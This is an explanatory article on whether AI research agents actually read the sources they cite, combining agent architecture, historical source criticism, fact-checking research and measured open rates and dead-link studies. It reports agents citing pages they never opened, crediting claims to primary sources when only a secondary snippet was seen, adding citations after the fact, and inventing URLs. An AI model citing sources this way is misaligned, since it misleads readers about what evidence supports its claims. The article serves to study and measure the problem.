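# Do AI research agents read the primary sources they cite?

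## What would it mean for a research agent to have read a source?

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, opens documents and writes a cited report over many steps. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer such systems, often under the name "deep research", and academic groups have released open versions that anyone can inspect. The reports look thoroughly researched, and most claims have links beside them to journal articles, statutes, company filings and news stories. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* that citations are a primary means of checking whether such a report is accurate.

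A link in a report may point to a document that the agent retrieved in full, or to one that it saw only as an address with a line or two of text in a list of search results. Both links look the same to a reader, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the question and the report.

### From question to report

The agent works in a loop, which Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, set out for a system they built at Qualcomm. A language model receives a question and a description of the tools it may use, such as a search tool. It then writes either a request to use a tool or a final answer. If it requests a tool, a surrounding program (the "harness") runs the request and appends the result to the text in front of the model, and the model writes again. That text is the model's context. At turn *t* it consists of

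$$C_t = (I, x, y_0, O_0, \ldots, y_{t-1}, O_{t-1})$$

where *I* holds the instructions and tool descriptions, *x* is the question, each *y* is something the model wrote earlier, and each *O* is what the harness returned. Apart from what training left in its internal parameters, the model has nothing else to go on.

The model limits what it can read before any page appears, because it chooses whether to search and what to search for. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to chat models with search tools. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The models' queries were also shorter than the users' prompts. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Research agents differ somewhat from chat assistants, but they start with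 the same choices about searching.

For each query, the search tool returns a list of addresses, usually with titles and snippets, which are short extracts of the pages. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined traces of OpenAI's Luna 5.6 model, which are records of its searches, page openings and other steps. Luna worked almost entirely from snippets that the tool had cut to a median of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. Developers can adjust this to some extent. One OpenAI setting controls how much text from the results the model receives, and another lifts the default cap on the total over a long run.

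Returning short extracts is sensible because whatever the harness returns normally stays in the context for the rest of the run, and a single question can take dozens of searches. CORE therefore divides documents into passages of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word fragment, about four characters of English), selects at most ten passages per query, and returns only the best-matching segment of each, about a tenth of the passage. The agent can request more of the surrounding text. CORE did better than two rival harnesses that open or summarise whole documents, so short extracts are not a defect in themselves. However, the tests used questions with short, definite answers, and answering those is a different task from weighing a body of evidence.

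Next, the agent may open a page, meaning that it takes a logged action to retrieve more than the search result showed. OpenAI's tool records searching, opening a page, and looking up a phrase within a page as separate actions. Some agents open most of the pages they cite, while others open almost none.

Even then, the agent may not receive the whole text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* retrieves the full text of a page or PDF and truncates it at a limit the developer can set. The manual's sample limit is 100,000 tokens. A typical research paper in PDF is about 125,000 tokens by the manual's estimate, so a fifth of it would be missing. A version of the tool from February 2026 also lets the model write code that filters the page first and discards the rest. The tool can't read pages that assemble their text with JavaScript.

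In some systems, the agent receives a second model's output instead of the page itself. When QUEST, an open agent from Ohio State University and Amazon, visits a page, a smaller model returns selected evidence and a short summary based on what QUEST is looking for at that moment. Once the context grows past a threshold, another model condenses the entire history into a structured note that sorts claims into trusted, untrusted and uncertain (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *QUEST*). The agent then starts afresh with the note in place of the pages, and it may reuse the trusted claims without checking them again.

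Larger systems divide the work among several agents, which adds handovers. Hirsch and colleagues examined three open systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher compresses retrieved pages, a researcher writes notes, and an orchestrator puts the report together. MS-Agent's searcher summarises at most 50,000 characters of a page, and TrajectoryKit's at most 200,000. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator works from notes and page digests, and never searches or fetches a document itself. AI-Q's orchestrator can retrieve a list of page titles and addresses, and can cite a page based on its title.

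Anthropic has described its own research product in similar terms. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, subagents explore different parts of a question before "condensing the most important tokens for the lead research agent". The condensing can be severe. In a customer-service example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, which follows the same design principle, an agent goes through a customer's full order history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens.

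The citations may come from another step. Claude's Research agent has a separate subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. When Xie and colleagues prepared QUEST's training examples, they had a model insert links into existing responses, using the agent's reasoning and its record of visited pages. A link added afterwards can be correct, but it is weak evidence of where the sentence came from. It leaves open the possibility of post-rationalization, in which a model produces the claim first and then finds a citation to fit it.

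### Primary and secondary sources

This loop doesn't require the agent to prefer one kind of document to another, but readers of a report usually have a preference. Los Angeles Harbor College Library's *Citations* explains that in American Psychological Association (APA) style, a primary source reports original content and a secondary source refers to content that first appeared elsewhere. Under that style, writers should if possible find the primary source, read it and cite it directly. For checking facts, a workable definition of a primary source is the document closest to the fact, such as the trial report, the statute, the dataset or the recorded speech. A secondary source is an account that draws on other documents, such as a news story, a review or a summary.

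Under that definition, the same document can be primary for one fact and secondary for another. A company's press release about a trial of its drug is a secondary source on what the trial found, and the trial report is a closer one. But the press release is the primary source on what the company told the public that morning, and the trial report is nearly useless for that.

In APA style, a writer who could not get hold of the original puts "as cited in" before the source they used, and includes only that source in the reference list. Himmelfarb Library's *APA Citation Style, 7th edition* explains that these words indicate that the writer has not read the original research. Agents' citations generally have no such marker. In OpenAI's format, a citation gives the page's address and title and the citation's place in the answer, but not whether the agent opened the page. Developers can also request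 a longer list called "sources", but OpenAI describes it both as the addresses that the search retrieved and as the ones the model "consulted", so the list doesn't settle whether the agent opened a page either.

### Five facts about a citation

Saying that an agent cited a document therefore leaves at least five things to establish.

1. Existence: the page exists, and a search returned it.
2. Opening: the agent retrieved the page beyond what the search result showed.
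3. Delivery: the passage that bears on the claim reached the model that wrote the claim.
4. Support: the page bears out the claim.
5. Influence: the passage affected what the model wrote.

The established term for support is "citation support", though many papers call it citation correctness or accuracy. The term for influence is "citation faithfulness", meaning that the model relied on the cited source in producing the claim. However, some papers use "faithfulness" for support, and Hirsch and colleagues use it for agreement between an agent's output and the material that agent received.

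Checking one of these facts mostly does not settle the others. It is easy to find citations to real papers that do not support the claim. *MagTrace* (2026) tested models on reporting the magnetic order of materials, the pattern in which their atomic magnets line up, with papers as evidence. When the model worked from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim for 21 of the 122 citations that had one available. Those papers were real, so a check for invented references would not have caught them. Nor does a paper's existence show that the model found it by searching, since the model named these real papers without any search returning them. The rate of contradiction fell from 17% from memory to 5% with a single search, and was 7% for the full agent.

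Opening and delivery come apart in both directions. A snippet may happen to contain the one sentence that matters, in which case the passage arrives although the agent opened nothing. An agent may open a page and still miss the passage, because the tool truncated the text or a summarising model left it out. (Summarising models also introduce errors of their own.)

Unlike the others, support is a relation between a page and a sentence, so it does not depend on what the agent did. Hirsch and colleagues give an example from AI-Q. Its orchestrator wrote that a Japanese study had found consumers willing to pay for food safety, and added some further points. Those additions had no basis in the notes the orchestrator had received, but the cited page does discuss some of them. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model was already familiar with the material. An auditor comparing only the page with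 the sentence would have found at least partial support, and might well have concluded that the agent had worked from the page.

A page can influence an answer without being cited. Amani and colleagues found that a non-trivial share of claims in chat answers could be traced to pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. An agent cannot open a page that does not exist, and a page cannot shape a claim during a run unless the model writing the answer receives something from it, even if only a title or a summary. Apart from these dependencies, each fact needs its own evidence, which is not always available. Google's Gemini Deep Research returns a report and its links with no record of the intermediate steps. Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count full-page fetches but could not tell how much text the model had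 received from the search alone.

An agent can be said to have read a source for a given claim if the passage bearing on that claim, in the document's own words, was in the context (*C<sub>t</sub>* in the notation above) when the model wrote the claim. This limited, functional sense of "read" does not imply that the model understood the passage or used it. It is also relative to the claim. An agent that received only the abstract of a trial report may have read enough for a sentence about the main result but nothing relevant to a sentence about side effects. If a helper model processed the full report and passed on a paraphrase, the writing model has read only the paraphrase.

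### An invented example: the drug trial

In an invented example, a user asks an agent whether a new heart-failure drug keeps patients out of hospital. The agent's search results include the trial report in a medical journal, with a title and an address but no extract. They also include the manufacturer's press release, with a snippet that breaks off mid-sentence after "reduced hospital admissions by 30 percent in patients". The agent opens neither page. Its report states that the drug reduced hospital admissions by 30 percent and links to the medical journal.

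The trial report meets the existence condition, since it is a real document and the search returned it. It fails the opening condition because the agent never opened it, as anyone with access to the trace can confirm. It also fails the delivery condition, because the only text about the result that reached the model was the fragment of the press release. The press release is a secondary source for this question, so the agent credited the claim to a better document than the one it had.

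The trial report may or may not support the claim. If it gives a 30 percent reduction for all patients, the citation is correct, and a reader who follows the link will find the number there. But if the missing end of the press release's sentence was "who had already had a heart attack", and the trial report gives 11 percent for patients overall, the citation fails. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so we can't tell from its trace which is true. Someone has to open the trial report to find out.

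The 30 percent figure most likely came from the press release. The trial report's title may have affected which link the model attached, but the results in the report could have influenced the sentence only through training, if the model's training data included the report. One way to test this is to rerun the agent with the press release removed from the search results. If the figure disappears, it probably came from the snippet. If it still appears, it more likely came from training, and the trial report may have influenced the sentence in a way that the trace does not record.

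An agent that opens the trial report may still not see the results for all patients. The fetch tool may truncate the text before them, or a summarising model may return only "admissions fell by 30 percent". The agent may well then write the same sentence with the same link, but the trace will now record that it opened the page.

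## What do historians and journalists ask of a source?

Historians call their rules for using documents source criticism, and the German historian Ernst Bernheim published a standard textbook on them in 1889. A later edition, *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (Bernheim, 1903), divides source criticism into two parts, according to lines that the philosopher Bernard Lonergan copied into his reading notes. Historians use external criticism to decide whether to admit a source as historical testimony, and internal criticism to establish whether the events it describes happened.

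*Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1898) uses the same two headings and gives far more examples. Historians have added a good deal since then, but *From Reliable Sources* (Howell and Prevenier, 2001) still teaches the basics of source criticism, and is meant for anyone who has to extract meaning from written material. Journalists have a separate tradition that is less theoretical and relies more on phoning people.

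### External criticism

Historians first ask who wrote a document, when and where. Langlois and Seignobos consider a document useless if nobody can answer any of these questions. A name on the cover suggests who wrote it but doesn't prove it. They give the example of the forger Vrain-Lucas, who offered the mathematician Michel Chasles signed autographs of Cleopatra, Vercingetorix and Mary Magdalene, which Chasles believed were real. Historians catch forgeries by examining the handwriting, the language, the stock formulas of official papers and the events a text mentions. A course text from FernUniversität in Hagen uses the example of a medieval papal charter, for which historians also examine the parchment, the ink and the seal.

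Langlois and Seignobos thought there was a very strong presumption that modern documents name their real authors, so forged authorship is probably not the main worry with the pages that agents cite. Finding out where a known author got the information, another part of external criticism, matters more here. If someone in Paris in 1890 copied a work from 1850 without saying so, the 1850 author is answerable for the copied parts. The ninth-century chronicler Einhard took some passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages have nothing to do with the ninth century.

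Editors in Germany and England therefore began printing borrowed passages in smaller type than original ones. Readers could see at a glance that some celebrated chronicles were compilations, worth no more than the works they copied. A news story that a journalist has rewritten from a press release does not mark borrowed passages this way.

### Internal criticism

Internal criticism starts by establishing what a text means. The meanings of words change over time. In the Middle Ages, "soldier" covered anyone who collected pay for services, according to Utrecht University's *History Research Guide*. Context matters too, and Langlois and Seignobos make it a rule to read a whole text before using a phrase from it. They were objecting to books stuffed with quotations that they call "shreds of phrases torn from passages". An agent that works from extracts of about 90 words can't follow this rule.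 The rule is demanding for people too, and Langlois and Seignobos concede that historians interpret most documents by a shorter method.

They also say that a reader who skips this step notices the phrases that fit what he already believes, takes them out of context, and unconsciously puts together an imaginary text in place of the real one. This is close to post-rationalization, except that the historian has the document open.

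Corfield, in *What's So Great About Historical Evidence?*, warns that historians who use an edited text often don't know what the editor left out, so they shouldn't draw conclusions from what it doesn't mention. The same applies to a page that a fetch tool has truncated. If an agent finds no mention of side effects in the part of a trial report it received, it can't conclude that the full report omits them.

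Once historians understand what a source means, they ask whether its author wanted to tell the truth and was able to. Langlois and Seignobos list reasons for doubt. The author may have hoped for some practical advantage, favoured a party, or wanted to please the public. He may have been badly placed to see the event, or have written it down years later. Some facts are beyond any single observer, such as the number of dead in a battle, which is usually an estimate. Langlois and Seignobos complain that reporters have published many accounts of meetings they did not attend, and warn that it is tempting to write one from the programme.

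They insist on asking these questions about each statement separately, because a careful author can be wrong about one thing and a biased author can be right about another. People tend instead to decide whether an author is trustworthy and, if so, believe everything the author wrote. In the invented drug trial, the manufacturer has an obvious interest in the 30 percent figure but little reason to misstate how many hospitals took part, so it would be equally careless to reject the whole press release or to believe all of it.

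Langlois and Seignobos think that how much one document can prove depends on the kind of fact. One document can show that somebody expressed an idea, but they hold that one statement is never enough to establish an event in the outside world. If only Thucydides reports a battle, the historian may write "Thucydides states" but should claim no more than that. They admit that historians ignore this advice, and a report that followed it everywhere would be tiresome to read. But the attribution takes only two words, and it shows the reader that the whole claim rests on one account.

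Most statements are second-hand. Even a general who describes his own battle is largely passing on what his officers told him. The historian has to trace a statement back through each intermediary to the person who first made it, then judge whether that person was an accurate observer. This chain usually breaks with old documents, but on the web it often survives as a series of links that someone still has to follow.

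### Counting independent witnesses

Tracing a statement back also shows how many independent witnesses there are. If three chroniclers describe an event and two of them copied the third, historians have one account. Langlois and Seignobos make the same point about manuscripts. Suppose twenty copies of a lost text survive, eighteen with one wording and two with another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the other one, only one manuscript independently supports the majority wording, and the historian has to compare the two wordings on their merits instead of counting copies.

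Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying, as when two exam candidates who sat side by side make the same odd errors. Very close agreement is also suspicious. Two people who saw the same event will notice different things and describe them in a different order, so accounts that match in every detail probably have a common origin. Langlois and Seignobos put more trust in two accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points. They refuse to assume that accounts are independent when the relationship between them is unclear. *Evidence Explained*, a modern manual on citing historical sources, likewise warns against basing conclusions on how often a fact is cited.

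Several reports of a figure are much stronger evidence than one if the reporters worked independently. Suppose a reporter is four times as likely to publish a figure if it is true as if it is false. If five reporters investigate independently and all publish it, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, but if four of them copied the fifth, the odds rise only by a factor of 4. If an agent's report on the heart-failure drug cites five news sites for the 30 percent figure, and all five journalists worked from the press release, the manufacturer is still the only source, though a reader would naturally find five citations more convincing than one.

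### How historians and students read the same documents

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, studied what historians do in practice rather than what the manuals say they should do. He asked eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud while reading eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began. Six of the historians had doctorates, two were doctoral candidates, and only four of the eight specialized in American history. The students were strong, with an average grade of 3.5 out of 4 and four years of history classes.

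Cowgill and Waring (2017) later reused Wineburg's documents and list them in *Historical Thinking*. The set included a deposition by 34 of the American militiamen, British diary entries, a London newspaper story, a letter of protest, a passage from a 1963 school textbook and an excerpt from a novel. Wineburg's participants also ranked the documents by trustworthiness.

The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. The textbook described the militiamen as standing their ground, which contradicts the eyewitness accounts from both the British and the American side. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel, but one student with perfect grades ranked it first because he thought it was "just reporting the facts".

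Knowing more about the Revolution doesn't explain the gap. Two of the students did better than one of the historians on a short quiz about the period. A medievalist who could answer only a third of the questions still read the letter of protest much as the specialists did, asking what its author was trying to achieve. Wineburg drew three habits from this work. *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (Baron, 2012) lists them as sourcing (looking at where a document comes from before reading it), corroboration (comparing documents) and contextualization (placing a document in its time and place).

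Each group had only eight people, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but 98 against 31 is a large difference. Cowgill and Waring repeated part of the study with seven social studies teachers and six students who had passed an advanced American history exam. They concluded that the participants lacked the skills for this kind of inquiry, so teaching the subject is evidently not enough to develop them. The habits also don't guarantee a correct reading. Two historians took a Yale president's use of the word "peasants" in 1775 as a sign of class snobbery. Wineburg points out that the word could then simply mean people who worked the land, and he leaves open what the president meant.

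### Verification in journalism

Journalists usually deal with living people and short deadlines, but they also try to trace a claim to its origin. A reporter who writes about a court ruling should get a copy of it. If another outlet has quoted a politician, the reporter looks for the recording or calls the politician's office.

Some magazines, most famously The New Yorker, also employ checkers who had no part in writing the article. A checker goes through it line by line and marks every statement that could be wrong, down to dates and the spelling of names. The checker then compares these statements with notes, recordings and documents that the writer hands over, telephones people who appear in the story, and consults outside experts. An earlier newspaper article is weak support, because its author may have made the same mistake. The process depends on the writer having supporting material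 for each statement, and a citation in an agent's report appears to imply roughly the same about the agent.

The International Fact-Checking Network at the Poynter Institute has a code of principles for organisations that publish fact-checks. Signatories agree to use the best available primary sources, and to explain why if they have to use a secondary one. This explanation has much the same purpose as "as cited in" in APA style. Signatories also agree to check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source where more than one is relevant, and to give readers enough detail to repeat the work.

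Mike Caulfield, an American specialist in digital literacy, has turned similar advice into a routine for ordinary web users. He calls it SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. The last step is necessary because people tend to drop the context when they pass things on. Even an accurate quotation can mislead if the sentence after it is left out.

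*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) opens with a Virginia textbook that told fourth-graders that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. The textbook's author told the Washington Post that she had done her research on the internet, and her sources included the site of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. The only Confederate document about drafting Black soldiers dates from seventeen days before Robert E. Lee's surrender in April 1865. Jackson had died in May 1863, so if she had traced the claim to that document, she could have seen from the date alone that it could not support the story.

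### Why fact-checkers leave the page

Wineburg and McGrew studied how experts judge an unfamiliar website. They gave ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates tasks on live sites, and told them to search and click as they normally would. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians is a group of at most a few hundred doctors that split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples.

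In another task, participants had to assess minimumwage.com, which opposes higher wages. The site presents itself as a project of a nonpartisan research body, the Employment Policies Institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs both. Participants who had not found the Institute after five minutes got a prompt and three more minutes.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
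|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's opening page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score on minimumwage.com before any prompt (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians would not choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the splinter group. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and examined its contents, and the official-looking logo and scientific layout often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to look up what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading.

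Seven of the ten historians mentioned the list of references under the College's article as a reason to trust it. One said the footnotes seemed credible and added, "I can trust this site". Six of the ten references were to peer-reviewed journals, and the others were to an online dictionary, two Yahoo News blogs and a legal advocacy group. But even from a perfect list, readers could not have learned who ran the organisation or whether it represented the research fairly. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had complained publicly that the College took language from his book out of context. Readers of an agent's report are in much the same position, because they see a list of reputable links but little sign of how the agent used them.

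The results seem to conflict with the historians' rule about reading the whole text, because the people who did best spent the least time on the page. One checker looked at the minimum-wage article for six seconds, then searched for the Institute. She skipped the first four results and opened SourceWatch, a site that tracks lobbying. She followed a footnote there to a public radio story and used the browser's search function to find the relevant passage.

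Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, reports that the fact-checkers often returned to read the original more closely after looking elsewhere. One checker left the College's page after eight seconds and came back after a minute and twenty seconds. He then stopped at a phrase about not singling out any group and, because of what he had learned elsewhere, recognised it as a coded objection to protecting gay students. He said he would never have known that from the article alone.

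Looking elsewhere was also bound to help in these two tasks, because both involved organisations whose names and self-descriptions were misleading. Participants had to decide whether a site deserved trust, not report accurately what an article contained. Someone who wants to know which evidence the minimum-wage article gives about Denmark has to read the article, and reading about the firm behind it won't help. Reading the text matters even more with a statute on a government website, since hardly anyone doubts the publisher and the difficulty is entirely in the wording.

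Whether a source is trustworthy is therefore a separate question from what it says. A reader can rightly trust a medical journal but cite it for a result it never published, or summarise a lobbyist's article perfectly but be wrong to believe it. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* quotes Wineburg as writing that critical thinking and reading "remain indispensable", although they are not enough on their own.

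The fact-checkers read very little of each page, as does an agent that answers from half a dozen search snippets, but the checkers were using quick looks to decide whom to believe. An agent that takes a figure from a snippet and links to the page is making a claim about the page's contents, and a quick look is much riskier for that purpose. The checkers were also selective about search results. Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, reports that they took longer than the others to sort through them, a habit that teachers call "click restraint".

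According to the same summary, the fact-checkers were "slower to reach their conclusions", but Wineburg and McGrew write in their abstract that the fact-checkers reached better conclusions "in a fraction of the time". The summary may describe a different task in the study, an open web search. Even so, someone who read only the summary would get the main finding on speed backwards.

### Questions to put to a citation

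Several of the questions that historians and journalists ask of a source apply directly to an agent's report. A reader can answer most of them with the cited page and a search engine, but needs the agent's trace to answer the last one.

1. Which document is closest to this particular fact, and does the citation lead to it?
2. Who published the cited page, and what do people with no connection to the publisher write about them?
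3. How did the author of the page know this, and did the author have a reason to shade it?
4. What does the relevant passage mean when read with the text around it, including any limits on who or what it covers?
5. If several citations support the claim, did their authors find it out independently or copy it from one another?
6. Did the passage itself reach the model that wrote the sentence, or only a snippet or another model's summary?

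## How often do agents open the pages they cite?

In the most detailed measurement so far, five of the six research systems with usable records opened less than a third of the pages they cited, and three of those five opened almost none. Singha Roy and colleagues published the measurement in October 2026 in a study of smoothing, which means stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited documents support.

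They gave seven systems 125 questions. Sixty-five came from ResearcherBench, a set about current AI research, and 25 from the expert-written part of ScholarQA-CS2. They picked the other 35 from two larger sets, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics, keeping only open-ended questions that require synthesizing the literature. One ResearcherBench question asks for a comparison of the objectives, methods and findings of two AI papers, LIMO and s1. Most readers would expect whoever wrote that comparison to have opened both papers.

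Four of the systems were general models with their makers' search tools: OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Gemini Deep Research, QUEST, and DR Tulu, a small open agent. The prompt for the four general models required them to ground every factual claim in sources they retrieved and to cite those sources, but it included no instruction to open any pages. The results therefore show these models' default behavior, which a stricter prompt might change.

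### Matching links to openings

Singha Roy and colleagues calculated an open rate by comparing the links in the reports with the pages the agent had retrieved during the run. One page can have several addresses, so they first removed tracking codes and trailing slashes and merged each preprint's abstract page with its PDF. They counted each cited link once per question set. A page counted as opened if the agent had retrieved it in any form.

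This standard is generous because it credits an agent with opening a paper even if the agent opened only the preprint's abstract page and then cited the PDF. For the OpenAI models, looking up a phrase within a page also counts. The open agent in *OpenResearcher* (2026) has a similar tool for finding exact strings. An agent that searches this way may receive little more than the lines around the match.

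OpenAI's tool records an action when the model opens a page, but it also returns opened pages inside the results of other actions. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore identified openings by the header that marks opened text. Counting only the recorded page-opening actions would have missed about three quarters of the openings and might have put Luna's rate near 5% instead of 19%. They counted successful uses of the full-page fetch tool for the Claude models, calls to the browsing tool for DR Tulu, and page visits for QUEST.

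| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 5.6 | 19.2% (95 of 496) | 13.3% (34 of 256) | 9.3% (27 of 291) | 8.9% (17 of 190) |
| Sol 5.6 | 27.7% (169 of 611) | 30.0% (88 of 293) | 16.1% (68 of 422) | 28.2% (70 of 248) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% (34 of 1,458) | 3.5% (19 of 536) | 1.1% (8 of 750) | 1.1% (6 of 559) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% (12 of 1,277) | 2.3% (13 of 561) | 1.3% (10 of 751) | 0.2% (1 of 471) |
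| DR Tulu | 0.5% (5 of 1,082) | 0% (0 of 445) | 0% (0 of 303) | 0% (0 of 290) |
| QUEST | 73.8% (217 of 294) | 64.9% (63 of 97) | 30.5% (36 of 118) | 29.4% (25 of 85) |
| Gemini Deep Research | no data | no data | no data | no data |

Luna opened none of the pages it cited for 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports. All 95 openings came from the other 20 runs, an average of nearly five each. For any single Luna report, the model therefore probably opened none of the cited pages. Sonnet 5 opened none for 44 of its 65 reports and averaged fewer than two per report for the other 21.

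The rates also depend on how many links an agent cites. Luna opened about 1.5 cited pages per report on both ResearcherBench and DeepResearch Bench II, but its rate was half as high on the latter because it cited twice as many links. On the same 65 questions, Sonnet 5 cited almost three times as many links as Luna, which lowers its rate, but it also opened far fewer pages. When QUEST's rate dropped from 74% to 29%, the number of cited pages it opened also fell, from more than three per report to about 1.5.

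### What the open rates show about reading

It would be a mistake to rank the providers by these numbers, because an unopened page means something different in each system.

When Luna cited a page without opening it, the model had usually received only a snippet of about 90 words, or a few times that if several searches returned the same page. A snippet can be enough to support a sentence about a paper's main result, but it's unlikely to include the paper's limitations. Luna's open rate is therefore a fair estimate of how often it could have read more than a fragment. The same is probably true of Sol, which uses the same tool. Even for these two models, the text they received from an opened page may not have included the passage relevant to the claim.

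The Claude figures are much less informative because Anthropic encrypts its search results. Sonnet 5 may have seen one sentence or a long extract from a page it never fetched. The 2% shows that Sonnet 5 rarely used the tool that retrieves full text, but it may well have read more of its sources than Luna did.

DR Tulu called its browsing tool five times in the whole study, so almost everything it received from its sources came through search results.

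QUEST has the highest open rate, but that 74% measures how often it sent a helper model, GPT-5-mini, to the page. QUEST's writing model received only GPT-5-mini's extracts and summaries. It can be said to have read the passages that were extracted word for word, but it could not detect anything that GPT-5-mini left out.

The lack of records for Gemini Deep Research may not be permanent. In November 2026, *PatchScout* (2026) compared several systems for collecting web pages on a theme, and obtained both the intermediate addresses that Gemini had visited and the ones it cited. With both lists, an auditor could calculate an open rate for Gemini, provided that "visited" means the system fetched the page. *PatchScout* could not get statistics on tool use from Claude's Deep Research product.

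As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published comparable open rates for newer models than these.

### Links to pages that never existed

Without a trace, readers can't calculate an open rate, but they can look for links that lead nowhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked about 23,000 links in answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written for a benchmark of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English.

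Rao and colleagues used a program to request each cited address. If the server returned an error or didn't respond, the program looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the link as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. If the archive had no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the cited addresses showed no sign of ever having existed.

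| System | Links checked | Dead, never archived | Dead, archived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

An agent can't have opened a page at an invented address, but it may have opened a real page and then written the address wrongly. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents combine patterns from addresses they have retrieved into plausible new ones. An invented address is therefore strong evidence that the link is wrong, but weaker evidence that the agent had no source at all.

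They also conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than chat models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%, which suggests that multi-step research might make the problem worse. But they tested only two such agents, and Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the links. OpenAI Deep Research had a lower rate than six of the eight chat models, so the difference may have more to do with Gemini than with deep research.

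The archive test makes mistakes in both directions. Many real pages are missing from the Wayback Machine, and if one of these goes offline, the test counts it as invented. The test can also miss an invented address if the site answers any request with a normal-looking page. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that refused access to their program. But when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% were online, so the exclusion can't have left out many invented addresses. Gaps in the archive push the rates up, so the published rates aren't clearly too low overall.

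Data from Amani and colleagues give a rough idea of the error. They applied a similar test to links in chats donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The test counted 2.0% of ChatGPT's citations to pages that its own search had returned as hallucinated (3,190 of 159,580), compared with 1.0% of citations that matched no search result (87 of 8,930). A search engine normally lists pages that exist, so if the test mainly caught invented addresses, the rate should be higher among citations that matched no search result. Most of the 3,190 were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them.

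An error of one or two percentage points would explain a good part of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3%, but very little of Gemini's 13%. The comparison is rough because some of the donated chats were years old, so their links had more time to stop working. On the other hand, Amani and colleagues counted only explicit "not found" responses, while Rao and colleagues also counted server errors and timeouts.

Rao and colleagues tested systems from 2025, and some later chat models do better. Amani and colleagues ran newer models on their 1,000 prompts and classed one of GPT-5.3-chat's 534 cited links as hallucinated, along with 1.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

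Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to 2,177 expert questions, and 8.2% of these were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. The researchers took the links from structured fields in the providers' responses, such as the blocks in which Anthropic returns search results, so many are probably pages that a search tool listed rather than addresses that a model wrote. The dead links may therefore reflect problems with the search index more than with the model.

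### Dead links to real pages

About 65% of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links pointed to pages that the archive had saved. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent did search the web, using an index that still listed pages that no longer existed. Four OpenAI chat models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions) had roughly 110 dead links between them, and the archive had saved none of those pages, which suggests that the models made up the addresses.

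I find the second inference more convincing than the first.

A stale link is poor evidence either way on whether the agent opened the page. Models can reproduce real addresses from their training data, and some of those pages later go offline, so a stale link can come from training as easily as from a search. The page may also have been online when the agent opened it and disappeared before anyone checked.

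### Repairing links

Dead links are easy to catch automatically. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool that checks a link by requesting the address and, if the server reports that the page doesn't exist, looking it up in the Wayback Machine. They let three models use the tool while answering 435 of the expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

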